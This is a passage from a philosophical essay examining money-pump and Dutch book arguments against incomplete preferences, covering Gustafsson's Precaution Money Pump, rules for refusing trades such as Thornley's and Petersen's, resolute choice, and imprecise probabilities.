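Precaution protects the woman only if she has a safe option, and in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, which Gustafsson takes from Hammond, she has none. As in the case of the coffee and the tea, she first chooses between two branches. One leads to a choice between the apple and the orange minus ten cents, and the other to a choice between the orange and the apple minus ten cents. Neither branch is safer, so precaution gives her no reason to prefer one.

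But this is a poor scheme for the exploiter. Suppose the woman starts with the apple. She may end up with the apple for free, the orange for free, the orange for ten cents or the apple for ten cents. Only the last case involves her paying for something she already had, and the exploiter can't predict from her preferences which case he will get.

### Paying ten cents to avoid paying twenty

Gustafsson's solution is the Precaution Money Pump. The woman holds the apple and knows that she will get up to four offers, each only if she has refused the one before:

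1. Pay ten cents and keep the apple (A−).
2. Pay twenty cents and keep the apple (A−−).
3. Swap the apple for the orange (B).
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay ten cents (B−).

Accepting any offer ends the series. If she refuses all four, she keeps the apple and her money. Her gap is wide enough that these small charges don't give her a preference between the fruits. The table starts from the last offer.

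| Offer | If she accepts | What refusing could rationally lead to | What she may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− | A | Either |
| 3 | B | A or B− | Accept only |
| 2 | A−− | B | Either |
| 1 | A− | A−− or B | Accept only |

At the fourth offer, she has no preference between the apple and the ten-cent orange, so neither choice would be irrational. At the third offer, she can have the orange for free. If she refuses, she might end up paying ten cents for it, and the only other possible result is the apple, which she doesn't prefer to the orange. Precaution therefore requires her to take the free orange.

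At the second offer, she foresees this, so her choice is in effect between the apple minus twenty cents and the orange, and she can't rank those either. If she refuses the first offer, then, she might end up paying twenty cents for the apple. The only other possible result is the orange, which she doesn't prefer to the apple minus ten cents. Precaution therefore requires her to pay the ten cents at the first offer.

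The pump is forcing because she has to take its only step. Gustafsson adds that if her preferences are robust to small differences in money, the exploiter can string together many rounds of the pump and start by asking for a large sum.

This series isn't BI-terminating, since backward induction allows her to refuse the second offer and go on to the third. The earlier worry about self-trust might therefore seem to return. Gustafsson avoids it with a proof in three stages, which assumes only that she stays rational, and keeps trusting her own rationality, at offers that she can reach without an irrational choice:

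1. Suppose she could reach all four offers without an irrational choice. She might then do either thing at the fourth, so refusing the third would be irrational, and she couldn't have reached the fourth without an irrational choice after all.
2. Suppose she could reach the first three. She would then take the orange at the third, so she might do either thing at the second. Refusing the first offer would therefore be irrational, which again contradicts the supposition.
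3. Suppose she could reach only the first two. Refusing the second offer would then be irrational, so she would pay the twenty cents. But she would rather pay ten, so refusing the first offer would be irrational.

She therefore can't reach even the second offer without an irrational choice, and she has to pay.

### Which gaps the pump needs

Two comparisons matter most. The woman must not prefer the apple to the ten-cent orange, or she would keep the apple at the fourth offer. She also must not prefer the orange to the twenty-cent apple, or she would turn down the second offer.

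No one with complete and transitive preferences can meet both conditions. If an agent's preferences are complete, the first condition means that she likes the ten-cent orange at least as much as the apple, and the second means that she likes the twenty-cent apple at least as much as the orange. Since she likes each fruit better without a charge, transitivity would require her to prefer the orange to the apple and the apple to the orange. So agents with complete and transitive preferences pass the same test here that they passed in the cyclic pumps.

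The woman's gap thus has to survive a charge on either fruit. But Gustafsson stipulates only that a gap, unlike indifference, survives some charge on one of them. To extend this to the other fruit, he assumes that rationality requires what he calls Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. If a gap survives a small enough cost attached to one option, it must also survive some cost attached to the other. He reasons that the agent is perplexed about how the two compare, and that if this perplexity can persist despite small costs on one option, it should be able to persist despite small costs on the other.

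The pump can fail without symmetry. Suppose the gap remains when there is a twenty-cent charge on the apple, but any charge on the orange makes her prefer the apple. She would then keep the apple at the fourth offer, so refusing the third would no longer risk her paying ten cents for the orange. She could turn down the first two offers and end up with either fruit for free.

Yet believable gaps of this kind are hard to find. Suppose we represent her, as Rabinowicz did, as undecided between several complete rankings. She has a gap if at least one ranking puts the apple above the orange and at least one does the reverse. If each ranking does so by some margin, a small enough charge on either fruit changes neither order, so the gap remains whichever fruit carries the charge. Costs that come only in whole coins could be an exception, but Gustafsson can again replace the certain loss of a coin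 with a small chance of losing one.

He also considers options that have no souring. Someone might have a gap between existing and never having existed, for example, and it is unclear what a slightly worse version of never having existed would be. He excludes such cases by restricting the theory to outcomes that could result from a decision the agent might face. This restriction is reasonable, and the pump still works against ordinary gaps, so denying symmetry is not a promising way to avoid it.

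### An agent that knows how it will choose

The tie-breaking objection is more serious. Suppose the woman always takes the apple when she has no preference between an apple and an orange, and she knows this about herself. She can see that if she turns down the first offer, she will turn down the others too and keep her apple without paying. A woman who always takes the orange can see that she would get it for free at the third offer. Neither has anything to guard against, but according to the precaution argument, both must pay ten cents.

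Such habits need not be irrational. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, analyses how people can choose rationally with incomplete preferences, and suggests that this helps explain several supposed anomalies, including people's tendency to stick with what they have. Someone with a stable habit of this kind would have good evidence about how she will handle a gap in her preferences.

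Gustafsson replies that his derivation makes no assumptions about the agent's beliefs, so its premises should be just as plausible when she is certain what she will do. He suspects that the objection appeals to people because they think someone who is certain she will follow a rule would be irrational to break it. If so, taking the ten-cent apple could be irrational at the second step, and step 5 of the derivation would fail. But he regards this as denying Decision-Tree Separability, and treats it as a version of sticking to a plan.

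His reply is a problem for the defender of gaps if the habit is supposed to be a requirement. If rationality always required the woman to take the apple, even when she had to pay twenty cents for it, she would be hard to tell apart from someone who prefers apples. She would avoid the pump, but she would no longer be much of an example of an agent with a gap.

However, the objection relies only on her prediction of what she will choose, so the habit need not be binding. Elsewhere in these arguments, an agent with foresight acts on what she expects to choose later, but here she has to take account of every choice she could make without being irrational, even those she is sure she won't make. It is odd that rationality should require her to pay for protection against an event to which she assigns zero probability.

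The derivation doesn't mention her beliefs, but that is no defence if one of its premises should have. The obvious candidate is the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which requires only that the agent know which offers are coming. The man with the bus pass turned down a free parking permit and then bought it for $5. Suppose he had every reason to be sure he would keep the pass and then, to his own surprise, didn't. He paid for something he could have had for free, but he didn't knowingly set out to do so. One could reasonably say that he misjudged himself on good evidence, and that none of his choices was irrational.

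### Whether there is anything to guard against

Even an agent that can't predict its choices may not need protection from them. At the third offer, the woman might refuse the orange and then pay ten cents for it. But nobody can make her pay, and if she wants to avoid that result, she can keep the apple when the time comes. Precaution makes sense against something outside one's control or a later self with different preferences, but she faces neither.

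We can also test the rule by treating her later choice as a matter of chance. Suppose she thinks the apple might be worth anything from 50 cents less to 50 cents more than the orange, and has a preference only when all these valuations agree. If she turns down the free orange, she ends up with either the apple or the ten-cent orange. On the valuation most favourable to the apple, refusing gains her 50 cents if she ends up with the apple and loses her ten cents if she doesn't, so refusing is better unless the chance of ending up with the ten-cent orange is at least five in six. At any lower chance, she has no preference for taking the free orange, but precaution would require her to take it even if the chance were one in a million.

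If she were indifferent between the apple and the orange, even a one-in-a-million risk would be a good reason to take the orange, since she would have nothing to gain by refusing. The appeal of precaution may come from cases like this. But if she has a preferential gap between the two, she is not indifferent, and the same tiny risk need not decide her choice.

The argument from chance doesn't refute Gustafsson's derivation, which doesn't use probabilities, but it weakens his more direct defence of a broader rule, precautionary backward induction. This rule forbids choosing one option over another if the first could rationally lead to an outcome worse than some outcome the second could rationally lead to, and the reverse isn't true. He argues that such an option has a potential downside and no potential upside, but admits that this argument is slightly less conclusive than the derivation.

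Applied to gambles, the same "no upside" reasoning has a startling result. Suppose we require an agent to prefer one option to another if it sometimes gives a result she prefers and never gives a result she likes less. Now consider two tickets for a coin toss:

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Orange minus ten cents | Apple plus ten cents |
| Second | Apple minus ten cents | Orange plus ten cents |

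The woman must prefer the orange to the first ticket, because the orange is better on heads and she has a gap on tails. She must prefer the first ticket to the apple, because the ticket is better on tails and she has a gap on heads. For the same reasons, she must prefer the apple to the second ticket and the second ticket to the orange, so her preferences form a cycle.

An opponent of gaps could welcome this, since it would show that anyone with a wide enough gap is committed to a cycle. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues against gaps from dominance. But a defender can reply that the rule is at fault, because it treats an option the woman can't compare as though it offered no advantage. She might well have more to gain from the apple than from the orange, even though she can't tell.

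### The third offer and the exploitation standard

The third offer causes another problem by Gustafsson's own standard. If the woman refuses the free orange and then takes the ten-cent one, she has given up an apple and ten cents for an orange. She has no preference between what she started with and what she ended with, and she never held the free orange. So this is not exploitation, and it counts as irrational only under the Irrationality of Single Sourings, not under the Principle of Unexploitability.

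Gustafsson dismisses the Dual-Souring Money Pump because it may end in a trade that is neither in the exploiter's interest nor contrary to the agent's. Someone who finds that convincing can say the same about refusing the free orange and paying for it later. If the woman may refuse the orange at the third offer, the pump no longer works, because refusing the first offer could then leave her with the free apple. She prefers that to paying ten cents for the apple, so precaution doesn't require her to pay.

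He could answer that a finite two-step choice differs from the infinite series that led him to count only exploitation. That would justify the broader principle, but it would also make the Dual-Souring Money Pump harder to dismiss, since it is also finite. He would then need to explain why it is irrational to turn down the free orange and buy it one step later, but not necessarily irrational to choose the wrong branch and buy it there.

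### What is left without precaution

If we reject precaution, the exploiter has only the Single-Souring and Dual-Souring pumps, and neither forces the agent to lose anything. The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability therefore gives us no reason to think gaps are irrational. An agent with gaps might still lose money, especially if it chooses at random, but that is a reason for it to choose carefully.

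*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false, and that one crucial assumption probably is false. The argument against incomplete preferences is especially exposed to this kind of criticism because Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for it, compared with six for his argument against cycles. Assuming Minimal Unidimensional Precaution directly would shorten the list, but it would also give up the derivation that is supposed to make the rule convincing.

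If the argument succeeded, its conclusion would be less demanding than it sounds. A preference is a disposition to rank things if one compares them, so Gustafsson compares a rational agent to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. The conclusion also wouldn't settle how to describe every hard choice. His 2016 paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses someone who doesn't want to judge either a law career or a career as a clarinettist at least as preferred as the other. We can interpret her preferences as either incomplete or indeterminate.

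The failure of the argument would also affect Gustafsson's defence of the other axioms of expected utility theory, which relies on completeness. His argument for transitivity, for example, uses completeness to rule out preferring A to B and B to C while having a gap between A and C. His arguments for the remaining two axioms also rely on completeness. Only his case against cyclic preferences, which he makes first, doesn't need it.

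## Rules for refusing trades and what they cost

According to the precaution argument, the woman with the apple should pay ten cents because she might otherwise accept a bad offer later. She wouldn't need this protection if she had a rule about which trades to refuse. Philosophers and economists have proposed several such rules, which stop different money pumps and have different drawbacks.

### Keeping what one has

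Under the status-quo rule, an agent holding X accepts an offer of Y if and only if Y ≻ X. The economist Truman Bewley introduced a version of this rule in the 1980s, which he called the inertia assumption, for people who are unsure about probabilities. In his model, a person prefers one option to another only if it does better on average under every probability he takes seriously, and he otherwise keeps the status quo. If he thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 40% and 60%, a ticket that pays $20 if it rains is worth between $8 and $12 on average. He therefore won't swap $10 for the ticket or the ticket for $10, whichever he starts with.

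The economist Michael Mandler argued in papers from 2004 and 2005 that this kind of status-quo maintenance can be rational for people with incomplete preferences, even though their choices may look inconsistent, because it doesn't lead them to trade their way to something worse. An agent that follows the rule trades only for things it prefers to what it has. If it started with A and traded its way to A−, it would prefer each thing it received to the one before. Since it also prefers A to A−, its preferences would form a cycle. So an agent without cyclic preferences can't trade its way to a souring of anything it has held.

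The woman with the apple therefore refuses the orange in the Single-Souring Money Pump. In the Precaution Money Pump, she turns down all four offers and keeps her apple and her money. Someone choosing between coffee and tea starts with no drink, so the rule doesn't determine which one she takes, but it requires her to keep whichever she takes. The rule doesn't help with a closed menu, such as the one the tenant faced when her lease ran out.

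If the agent's preferences are cyclic, the rule makes it trade as a myopic agent would. It pays in the Standard Money Pump, in the pump with repeated offers and in Dougherty's ice cream pump, but not in the Upfront Money Pump.

The rule may keep the agent from ever reaching something better. Suppose the woman has a bruised apple (A−). One neighbour will give her an orange (B) for it, and another will give her a fresh apple (A) for an orange. She has a preferential gap between the bruised apple and the orange, so she refuses the first swap and never gets the fresh apple.

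John Wentworth once saw nothing inherently wrong with an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell retract this view and argue that incomplete preferences lead an agent to follow a plan worse than another available to it. The woman's refusal is an example, although she only missed out on a benefit and no one exploited her.

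### Remembering what one turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a less restrictive rule. Once the agent has turned down an option X, it may not choose anything it likes less than X. Giving something up in a trade counts as turning it down. So the woman may swap her apple for the orange, but she may not then pay ten cents to get the apple back.

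The rule also removes the reason for paying in the Precaution Money Pump. If she turns down the ten-cent apple, she may not take the twenty-cent apple at the next offer, and if she turns down the free orange, she may not take the ten-cent orange. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to a free apple or a free orange, so she has no worse outcome to avoid by paying.

Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can use backward induction. Consider an agent that can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. The proof has three steps:

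1. An agent that reasons backwards goes on only if it doesn't prefer A to both B and C.
2. Suppose the rule then forces it to act against a preference. It prefers B to C, but it has to take C because it turned down A, which it prefers to B.
3. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C. It therefore prefers A to both of the remaining options, which contradicts the first step.

The rule may forbid every option available to an agent that doesn't know what is coming. Suppose the woman swaps her apple for the orange, and a dog unexpectedly eats the orange. She can now buy another apple for ten cents or go hungry. She prefers the apple she gave up to either option, so the rule as worded permits neither.

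An agent with cyclic preferences can be left with no permitted choice even if it knows what is coming. Suppose the exploiter makes three offers and repeats any the agent refuses. The agent trades A for C, then refuses to trade C for B. At the last offer, it must choose between B and C again. The rule forbids taking B, because the agent gave up A, and forbids keeping C, because the agent turned down B. To follow the rule throughout, the agent must refuse C at first, accept it when the exploiter offers it again, and then refuse B, even though it prefers B to C.

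In the Upfront Money Pump, the rule stops the agent from losing money, but the agent must again act against a preference. The rule forbids it to take B after turning down A−, or C after turning down B. The agent therefore keeps A for free, although at the last offer it would rather have C.

Even when the rule works as intended, it can forbid one agent a trade that it allows another with the same preferences and options, because their past choices differ. Suppose Ana and Bea each have an orange and can swap it for an apple by paying ten cents. Both have the same preferential gap between the two fruits. Ana gave up a free apple to get her orange, so she must refuse the swap. Bea received her orange as a present, so she may accept.

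### Comparing whole plans

Thornley's rule, as worded, doesn't stop the woman from keeping her bruised apple, because she doesn't prefer the orange to it. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proposes a formal rule that also covers missed gains. Under this rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is permissible if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The plan is strongly maximal among those now available.
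- The agent did not previously have another acceptable plan that it preferred to this one.

To find the strongly maximal options, the agent first eliminates every option to which it prefers another. If it is indifferent between a remaining option and an eliminated one, it then eliminates the remaining option too. Suppose A ≻ B, B ∼ C and A ∥ C. The ordinary rule for incomplete preferences permits A or C, since the agent prefers nothing to either. Strong maximality permits only A, because the agent is indifferent between C and B, which it has already eliminated.

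The woman with the bruised apple could end up with that apple, the orange or the fresh apple. She prefers the fresh apple to the bruised one, so she is not allowed to keep the bruised one. She must trade it for the orange, which she can then keep or swap for the fresh apple.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, which is more than Gustafsson demands. The theorems show that Dynamic Strong Maximality makes agents invulnerable under these conditions:

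- The agent's preferences contain no cycle of "at least as preferred as" in which one of the steps is a strict preference. This is weaker than transitivity.
- The agent has a finite number of plans and knows the structure of the decision problem, though it may be uncertain about chance events.
- Where chance is involved, the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the problem, and it values each plan by what it would do in every contingency.
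- If the agent uses naive choice, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that uses backward induction doesn't need this condition.

A plan covers contingencies, so the woman whose orange was eaten is no longer stuck. She can plan from the start to take the orange and buy an apple if anything happens to it. Whether this plan is acceptable depends on how likely a mishap is. If she does buy the apple, she doesn't have to regret it as a breach of her rule.

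The theorems also don't extend to the Infinite Money Pump, where an agent can't avoid forgoing a gain, and they don't help an agent with cyclic preferences. Petersen notes that Richard Bradley proved that strong maximality always leaves an agent something to choose only if the agent's preferences meet the first condition.

### Sticking to a plan

Resolute choice, which McClennen introduced in 1990, means following an adopted plan even if one would otherwise have chosen differently. A resolute agent that knows the offers in advance can avoid any of these pumps by adopting a plan that doesn't involve paying.

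In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid paying only by refusing an option it prefers to the one it ends up with. If it plans to keep A, it must refuse C at the last offer, though it prefers C to A. If it plans to end with C, it must refuse B at the second offer, though it prefers B to C. If it plans to take B, it must refuse A− at the first offer, though it prefers A− to B.

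A resolute woman with incomplete preferences doesn't have this problem, because she can plan to end with the free apple or the free orange without ever turning down anything she prefers. The table compares how the rules work in practice.

| Money pump | Status-quo rule | Thornley's rule | Resolute choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (cyclic) | Pays for A | Ends with C for free | Ends with A, B or C for free, as planned |
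| Repeated offers (cyclic) | Pays for A | Ends with C for free, if it doesn't get stuck | Ends with A, B or C for free, as planned |
| Upfront (cyclic) | Ends with C for free | Keeps A for free | Ends with A, B or C for free, as planned |
| Single-Souring (incomplete) | Keeps the apple for free | Free apple or free orange | Free apple or free orange, as planned |
| Precaution (incomplete) | Keeps the apple for free | Free apple or free orange | Free apple or free orange, as planned |

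### How can a plan bind the agent?

It isn't obvious why a past decision should make an agent turn down something it now prefers. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resolute choice and rejects all of them as responses to money-pump arguments.

On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan even though it prefers not to. Petersen associates this idea with David Gauthier, and a commenter on Petersen's essay recalls that McClennen never describes resolute choice this way. Gustafsson objects that the agent's preferences already take account of everything it cares about, so acting against them would be irrational. Following the plan may still serve the agent's ends better than never having adopted it, but never having adopted it is no longer an option when the agent is deciding whether to swap A for C. The agent can then choose only between A and C, and it prefers C.

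The Revision Approach avoids this conflict by having the agent change its preferences when it adopts the plan. The agent would then prefer A to C and willingly refuse the last offer. This prevents the exploitation but concedes the argument, because having to give up cyclic preferences to avoid losing money does little to show that they were rational.

On the Constraint Approach, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, since people can usually break the plans they make. If an agent could bind itself, as Ulysses did when his crew tied him to the mast, doing so would be an extra option at the start of the problem, and so would changing its preferences. An exploiter could make either option unattractive by attaching a high enough cost to it, and the agent would face the original pump again.

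Another suggestion is that the agent cares about being steadfast. The Second-Order Approach treats this as a preference about its preferences, but Gustafsson thinks it belongs in the agent's overall preferences, along with everything else it cares about. The Fine-Grained Approach includes it there by treating "C, having broken my plan" as a different outcome from C, so the agent can prefer A to C reached by breaking its plan. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about an old plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have gone. He says it is also irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether one is being money pumped.

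This is a strong restriction, as he admits, because decision theorists often place no limits on what an agent may care about. People do care about finishing what they started, and a runner who completes a marathon for this reason isn't clearly irrational. But, as with Maurice's trips, unlimited redescription could make any series of choices rational, so a defender of the Fine-Grained Approach needs a way to allow the runner's concern without allowing every possible concern.

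The Conservative Approach is less demanding: the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences in the Upfront Money Pump, because that agent can avoid paying only by acting against a preference. But it is enough for the woman with the apple. If rationality required her to follow such a plan, the derivation of precaution would fail, and with it Gustafsson's argument against incomplete preferences.

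Gustafsson objects that deviating wouldn't be irrational. Suppose she planned to end up with her apple and has now reached the fourth offer in the Precaution Money Pump, where she can take the ten-cent orange instead. When she made her plan, she had no preference between the apple and the ten-cent orange. She presumably ruled out the latter only because she could have had the orange for free. That option is gone, so that reason no longer applies. Taking the ten-cent orange would make her earlier refusal of the free one look foolish, but Gustafsson thinks this has no bearing on what she should do now.

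### Should the past count?

The last step relies on Decision-Tree Separability, which means treating lost options as sunk costs. But the usual examples of the sunk cost fallacy involve people who make themselves worse off, such as someone who sits through a terrible film because she paid for the ticket. The woman who refuses the ten-cent orange because she could have had it for free gives up nothing she prefers to what she has.

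Separability is also in some tension with the Principle of Unexploitability. The principle applies to the woman's whole series of choices, but Separability makes the free apple irrelevant once she reaches the choice that would complete the series. If paying would make her choices irrational as a whole, it seems natural to count this as a reason against paying. Gustafsson's answer, that her mistake was giving up the apple, also depends on Separability.

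Gustafsson and Thornley disagree less about incomplete preferences than they seem to. Gustafsson claims only that the woman wouldn't be irrational to take the ten-cent orange, not that she would be irrational to refuse it. Thornley is asking how capable artificial agents will behave, so Thornley needs to show only that an agent can follow the rule without losing anything and has a good reason to. Gustafsson would still say that the woman should have paid at the first offer, but she has her apple and her ten cents, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

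It is harder to defend an agent with cyclic preferences by rejecting Separability, because the agent has to turn down something it prefers. Parfit's hitchhiker, a well-known case, suggests that turning down a preferred option can be worthwhile. A driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the man will pay him once they reach town. In town, the man would prefer to keep his money. If the man always acts on his preferences between the options still open, the driver will predict this and leave him behind. So the man does better if he is someone who would stick to a plan to pay.

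However, this shows only that being resolute can be useful, since the man might benefit from a disposition to act irrationally in town. Moreover, his problem arises because the driver predicts what he will do, and would arise even if his preferences were orderly. The agent in the Upfront Money Pump, by contrast, needs to be resolute only because its preferences are cyclic.

### Has the rule filled the gap?

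Suppose Ana gave up a free apple for her orange, and she follows a rule of never paying ten cents to trade it for an apple. One might say that she now prefers the orange to an apple that costs ten cents, so the rule has filled part of the gap in her preferences.

We can test this by changing what Ana is offered or what she gave up. If she had received the orange as a present, as Bea did, she might have traded it for the apple and ten cents. She also doesn't behave as if she were indifferent between the two fruits, since she may refuse this trade and an indifferent person would always accept it.

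Petersen makes a similar point about single choices. Suppose an agent chooses from A, A+ and B, and never takes A. We could explain this by saying it is indifferent between A+ and B. But if we offer it A+, B and B+, indifference implies it will always take B+. An agent with a gap might take A+ instead. So if we treat it as having complete preferences, we may predict its later choices wrongly.

An agent that follows the status-quo rule may keep A when offered B+, and keep B when offered A+. These choices show its gap even more clearly, because no complete and transitive ranking that ignores what the agent holds could explain both. Such a ranking would have to place A at least as high as B+, and B at least as high as A+, even though the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B.

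Critics worry that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality will come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, which matters because some proposals for safe AI depend on preferential gaps. Petersen and Eric Chen reply that we should distinguish what an agent may choose from what it does choose. Their example is a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have picked the water.

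A commenter on the essay objects that this puts all the trammelling at the start. An agent that picks a plan and never departs from it will act from then on as though its preferences were complete. I think both sides are partly right. The mule has a gap, and we would need to know that to predict what it would do on another day. But if an agent treated its whole life as one decision problem and chose a single plan for it, its gap might affect only that first choice.

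Petersen also considers agents that discover new choices along the way, and proves that if no new outcomes become available, such an agent remains free to choose among the options that were acceptable at the start. If new outcomes do appear, the agent may have to choose a particular option over another even though it can't rank the two, but there is a limit to how often this happens. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into groups, such that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but none from different groups. Then the agent remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups.

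This guarantee doesn't cover most everyday gaps. The woman can't rank an apple against an orange, but she would surely prefer the apple to an orange that cost $50, and she can compare that orange with a free one. So the outcomes don't fall into the separate groups that the proof requires. Another of Petersen's results does apply to her, provided that her preferences are transitive and chance plays no part. Under that result, she can choose freely between options she can't rank, as long as she prefers no other outcome to any of them. For example, she can choose either a free apple or a free orange if nothing better turns up.

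Whether an agent's preferences remain cyclic depends on how it keeps to its plan. If it revises its preferences, the cycle is gone. If it acts against them, the cycle remains, and it would trade A for C if it had made no plan to refuse. But an agent that planned to refuse C whenever it held A would act just like one that preferred A to C. Its preference for C might still explain why it felt tempted to trade, but would no longer affect what it chose.

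## Dutch books, two-sided betting and the refusal to bet

Dutch book arguments do for beliefs what money-pump arguments do for preferences. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is sure to lose money, and the arguments aim to show that an agent is irrational if its degrees of belief make such a set acceptable to it. Hájek describes them in *Dutch Book Arguments* as the most famous justification for the view that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. An agent could avoid the loss by declining to bet, but the classic version removes this option by requiring the agent to name a price for each bet and then buy or sell at that price, whichever its opponent chooses.

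### Naming a price

The betting quotient of a bet is its price divided by what it can pay out. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bet on H with stake S and betting quotient q costs qS. The buyer gains S − qS if H is true and loses qS if H is false. Someone who buys a $14 ticket that pays $20 if it rains bets at a quotient of 0.7. She gains $6 if it rains and loses $14 if it doesn't.

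The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified an agent's degree of belief in an event with its betting quotient for that event. In his set-up, the agent names its quotients first, and the opponent then chooses the size of each bet and which side the agent takes. The agent therefore has a reason to name quotients it considers fair. An agent that thinks rain is 70% likely would be foolish to name 0.5, because the opponent could then buy a bet on rain from it for less than the agent thinks the bet is worth.

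The set-up also assumes a single price at which the agent will take either side of a bet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains, de Finetti in effect held that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price. This is the two-sided betting requirement.

Suppose an agent names a betting quotient of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, with a stake of $1 on each. The opponent sells it both bets for $1.20. Exactly one bet pays $1, so the agent loses $0.20.

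Now suppose the agent names 0.4 for each ticket. If it buys both, it pays $0.80 and makes a net gain of $0.20. The opponent can inflict a loss only by buying the tickets from the agent. He pays $0.80 for the two, and the agent owes him $1 whatever the weather. The agent can avoid this $0.20 loss if it is allowed to decline to sell.

### Which losses depend on having to sell

The axioms of probability require every probability to be from 0 to 1, a certain event to have probability 1, and the probability of either of two incompatible events occurring to be the sum of their probabilities. If an agent's quotients break any of these rules, an opponent who chooses the sides of the bets can guarantee a profit. The table shows how.

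| Fault in the agent's prices | What the opponent does | Does the agent have to sell? |
|---|---|---|
| A price above 1 | Sells the agent the bet | No |
| A price below 0 | Takes the bet, and a payment, from the agent | Yes |
| A certain event priced below 1 | Buys the bet from the agent | Yes |
| Two incompatible events cost more separately than a bet on either | Sells the separate bets and buys the bet on either | Yes, with some exceptions |
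| Two incompatible events cost less separately than a bet on either | Buys the separate bets and sells the bet on either | Yes |

The prices of 0.6 and 0.6 are one of the exceptions. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay at most $1 between them, so the opponent only has to sell. An agent might instead be willing to pay $0.30 for a bet that the next marble from an urn is red, $0.30 for a bet that it is blue, and only $0.50 for a bet that it is red or blue. These prices break the addition rule, but an agent that buys the first two bets gains $0.40 if the marble is either colour and loses $0.60 otherwise. It is sure to lose only if it would also pay enough for a bet that the marble is neither colour. If it paid $0.50 for that bet, the three tickets would cost $1.10 and return $1.

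An agent that only buys bets from a finite set is open to a sure loss exactly when its prices are too high as a group, meaning that no probability function gives every event at least the price the agent would pay for it. If there is such a function, someone with those probabilities would expect at least to break even on each purchase, so the purchases couldn't be certain to lose together. All other violations of the probability axioms lead to a sure loss only if the agent must also sell at its prices. Examples are prices of 0.4 for an event and 0.4 for its complement, a price of 0.9 for a certain event, and a negative price.

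### Separate prices for buying and selling

In 1961, the statistician C. A. B. Smith proposed letting an agent name two prices for each bet, and Peter Walley built a general theory on this idea in 1991. The lower price is the most the agent would pay for the bet, and the upper price is the least it would sell the bet for. At prices between the two, Smith's agent may abstain and keep the status quo, as Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) explain in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*. De Finetti's theory is the special case in which the two prices are equal.

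Suppose an agent will pay up to $0.40 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and up to $0.40 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying the bet on no rain for $0.40 has the same results as selling the bet on rain for $0.60, since either way the agent gains $0.60 if it stays dry and loses $0.40 if it rains. So the agent will buy a bet on rain for up to $0.40, sell one for $0.60 or more, and do neither at prices in between. There is nothing wrong with this gap between its buying and selling prices. But an agent that will pay $0.60 for each bet will buy a bet on rain for $0.60 and sell the same bet for $0.40, so an opponent can repeatedly trade with it at a profit.

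The minimum condition on such prices is that they avoid sure loss, which means that no combination of bets the agent would accept loses money in every case. Walley's stronger condition, coherence, also rules out prices that are too low given the others. The agent with the marbles could get a bet on red or blue by buying the two separate bets for $0.60, so $0.50 isn't really the most it would pay. Coherent buying prices must satisfy three conditions:

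- The agent will pay at least the lowest amount the bet could return.
- The agent will pay at least as much for two bets together as the sum of its prices for each.
- If the stakes double, the price doubles, and likewise for any other multiple.

With two-sided prices, the second condition becomes an equation, which gives the ordinary rule for adding probabilities. One-sided prices give a weaker result, the envelope theorem. For bets that pay $1 if an event happens, the theorem implies that buying prices are coherent if and only if, for some set of probability functions, each price is the lowest probability that any function in the set gives the event. We can therefore represent the agent's degree of belief in rain by an interval, such as 40% to 60%, rather than a single number.

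The interval doesn't fully describe the agent's beliefs. Someone who knows that a coin's chance of landing heads is either 40% or 60%, but not which, may name the same two prices as someone who thinks it could be anything in between. Two-sided prices, by contrast, determine a single probability function.

Seamus Bradley's *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) connects the two-sided requirement to incomplete preferences. Bradley derives the probability axioms from four conditions on preferences between bets and rejects one of them, Complementarity. This condition requires an agent offered the two sides of a bet at some price to find at least one side at least as good as the other, which rules out a preferential gap between them. Bradley proves that without Complementarity, the agent's highest buying prices behave like the lower ends of intervals.

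His example uses an urn with 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. An extremely cautious bettor won't pay ten cents for a $1 bet on yellow or on blue. Under Complementarity, she must then pay 90 cents each for bets against yellow and against blue. She would also pay 60 cents for a bet against red, which is a good price. The three bets cost $2.40, and exactly two of them pay, so she loses $0.40. Bradley replies that she refused to bet on yellow because she had little evidence, not because she had evidence against it, so she has no more reason to pay 90 cents for a bet against yellow.

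In a joint 1962 work, de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage disagreed with Smith, arguing that an interval reflects incomplete knowledge of the agent's opinion rather than a different kind of opinion. Similarly, a triangle has a definite area even if we know only its longest and shortest sides and can calculate only a range for the area.

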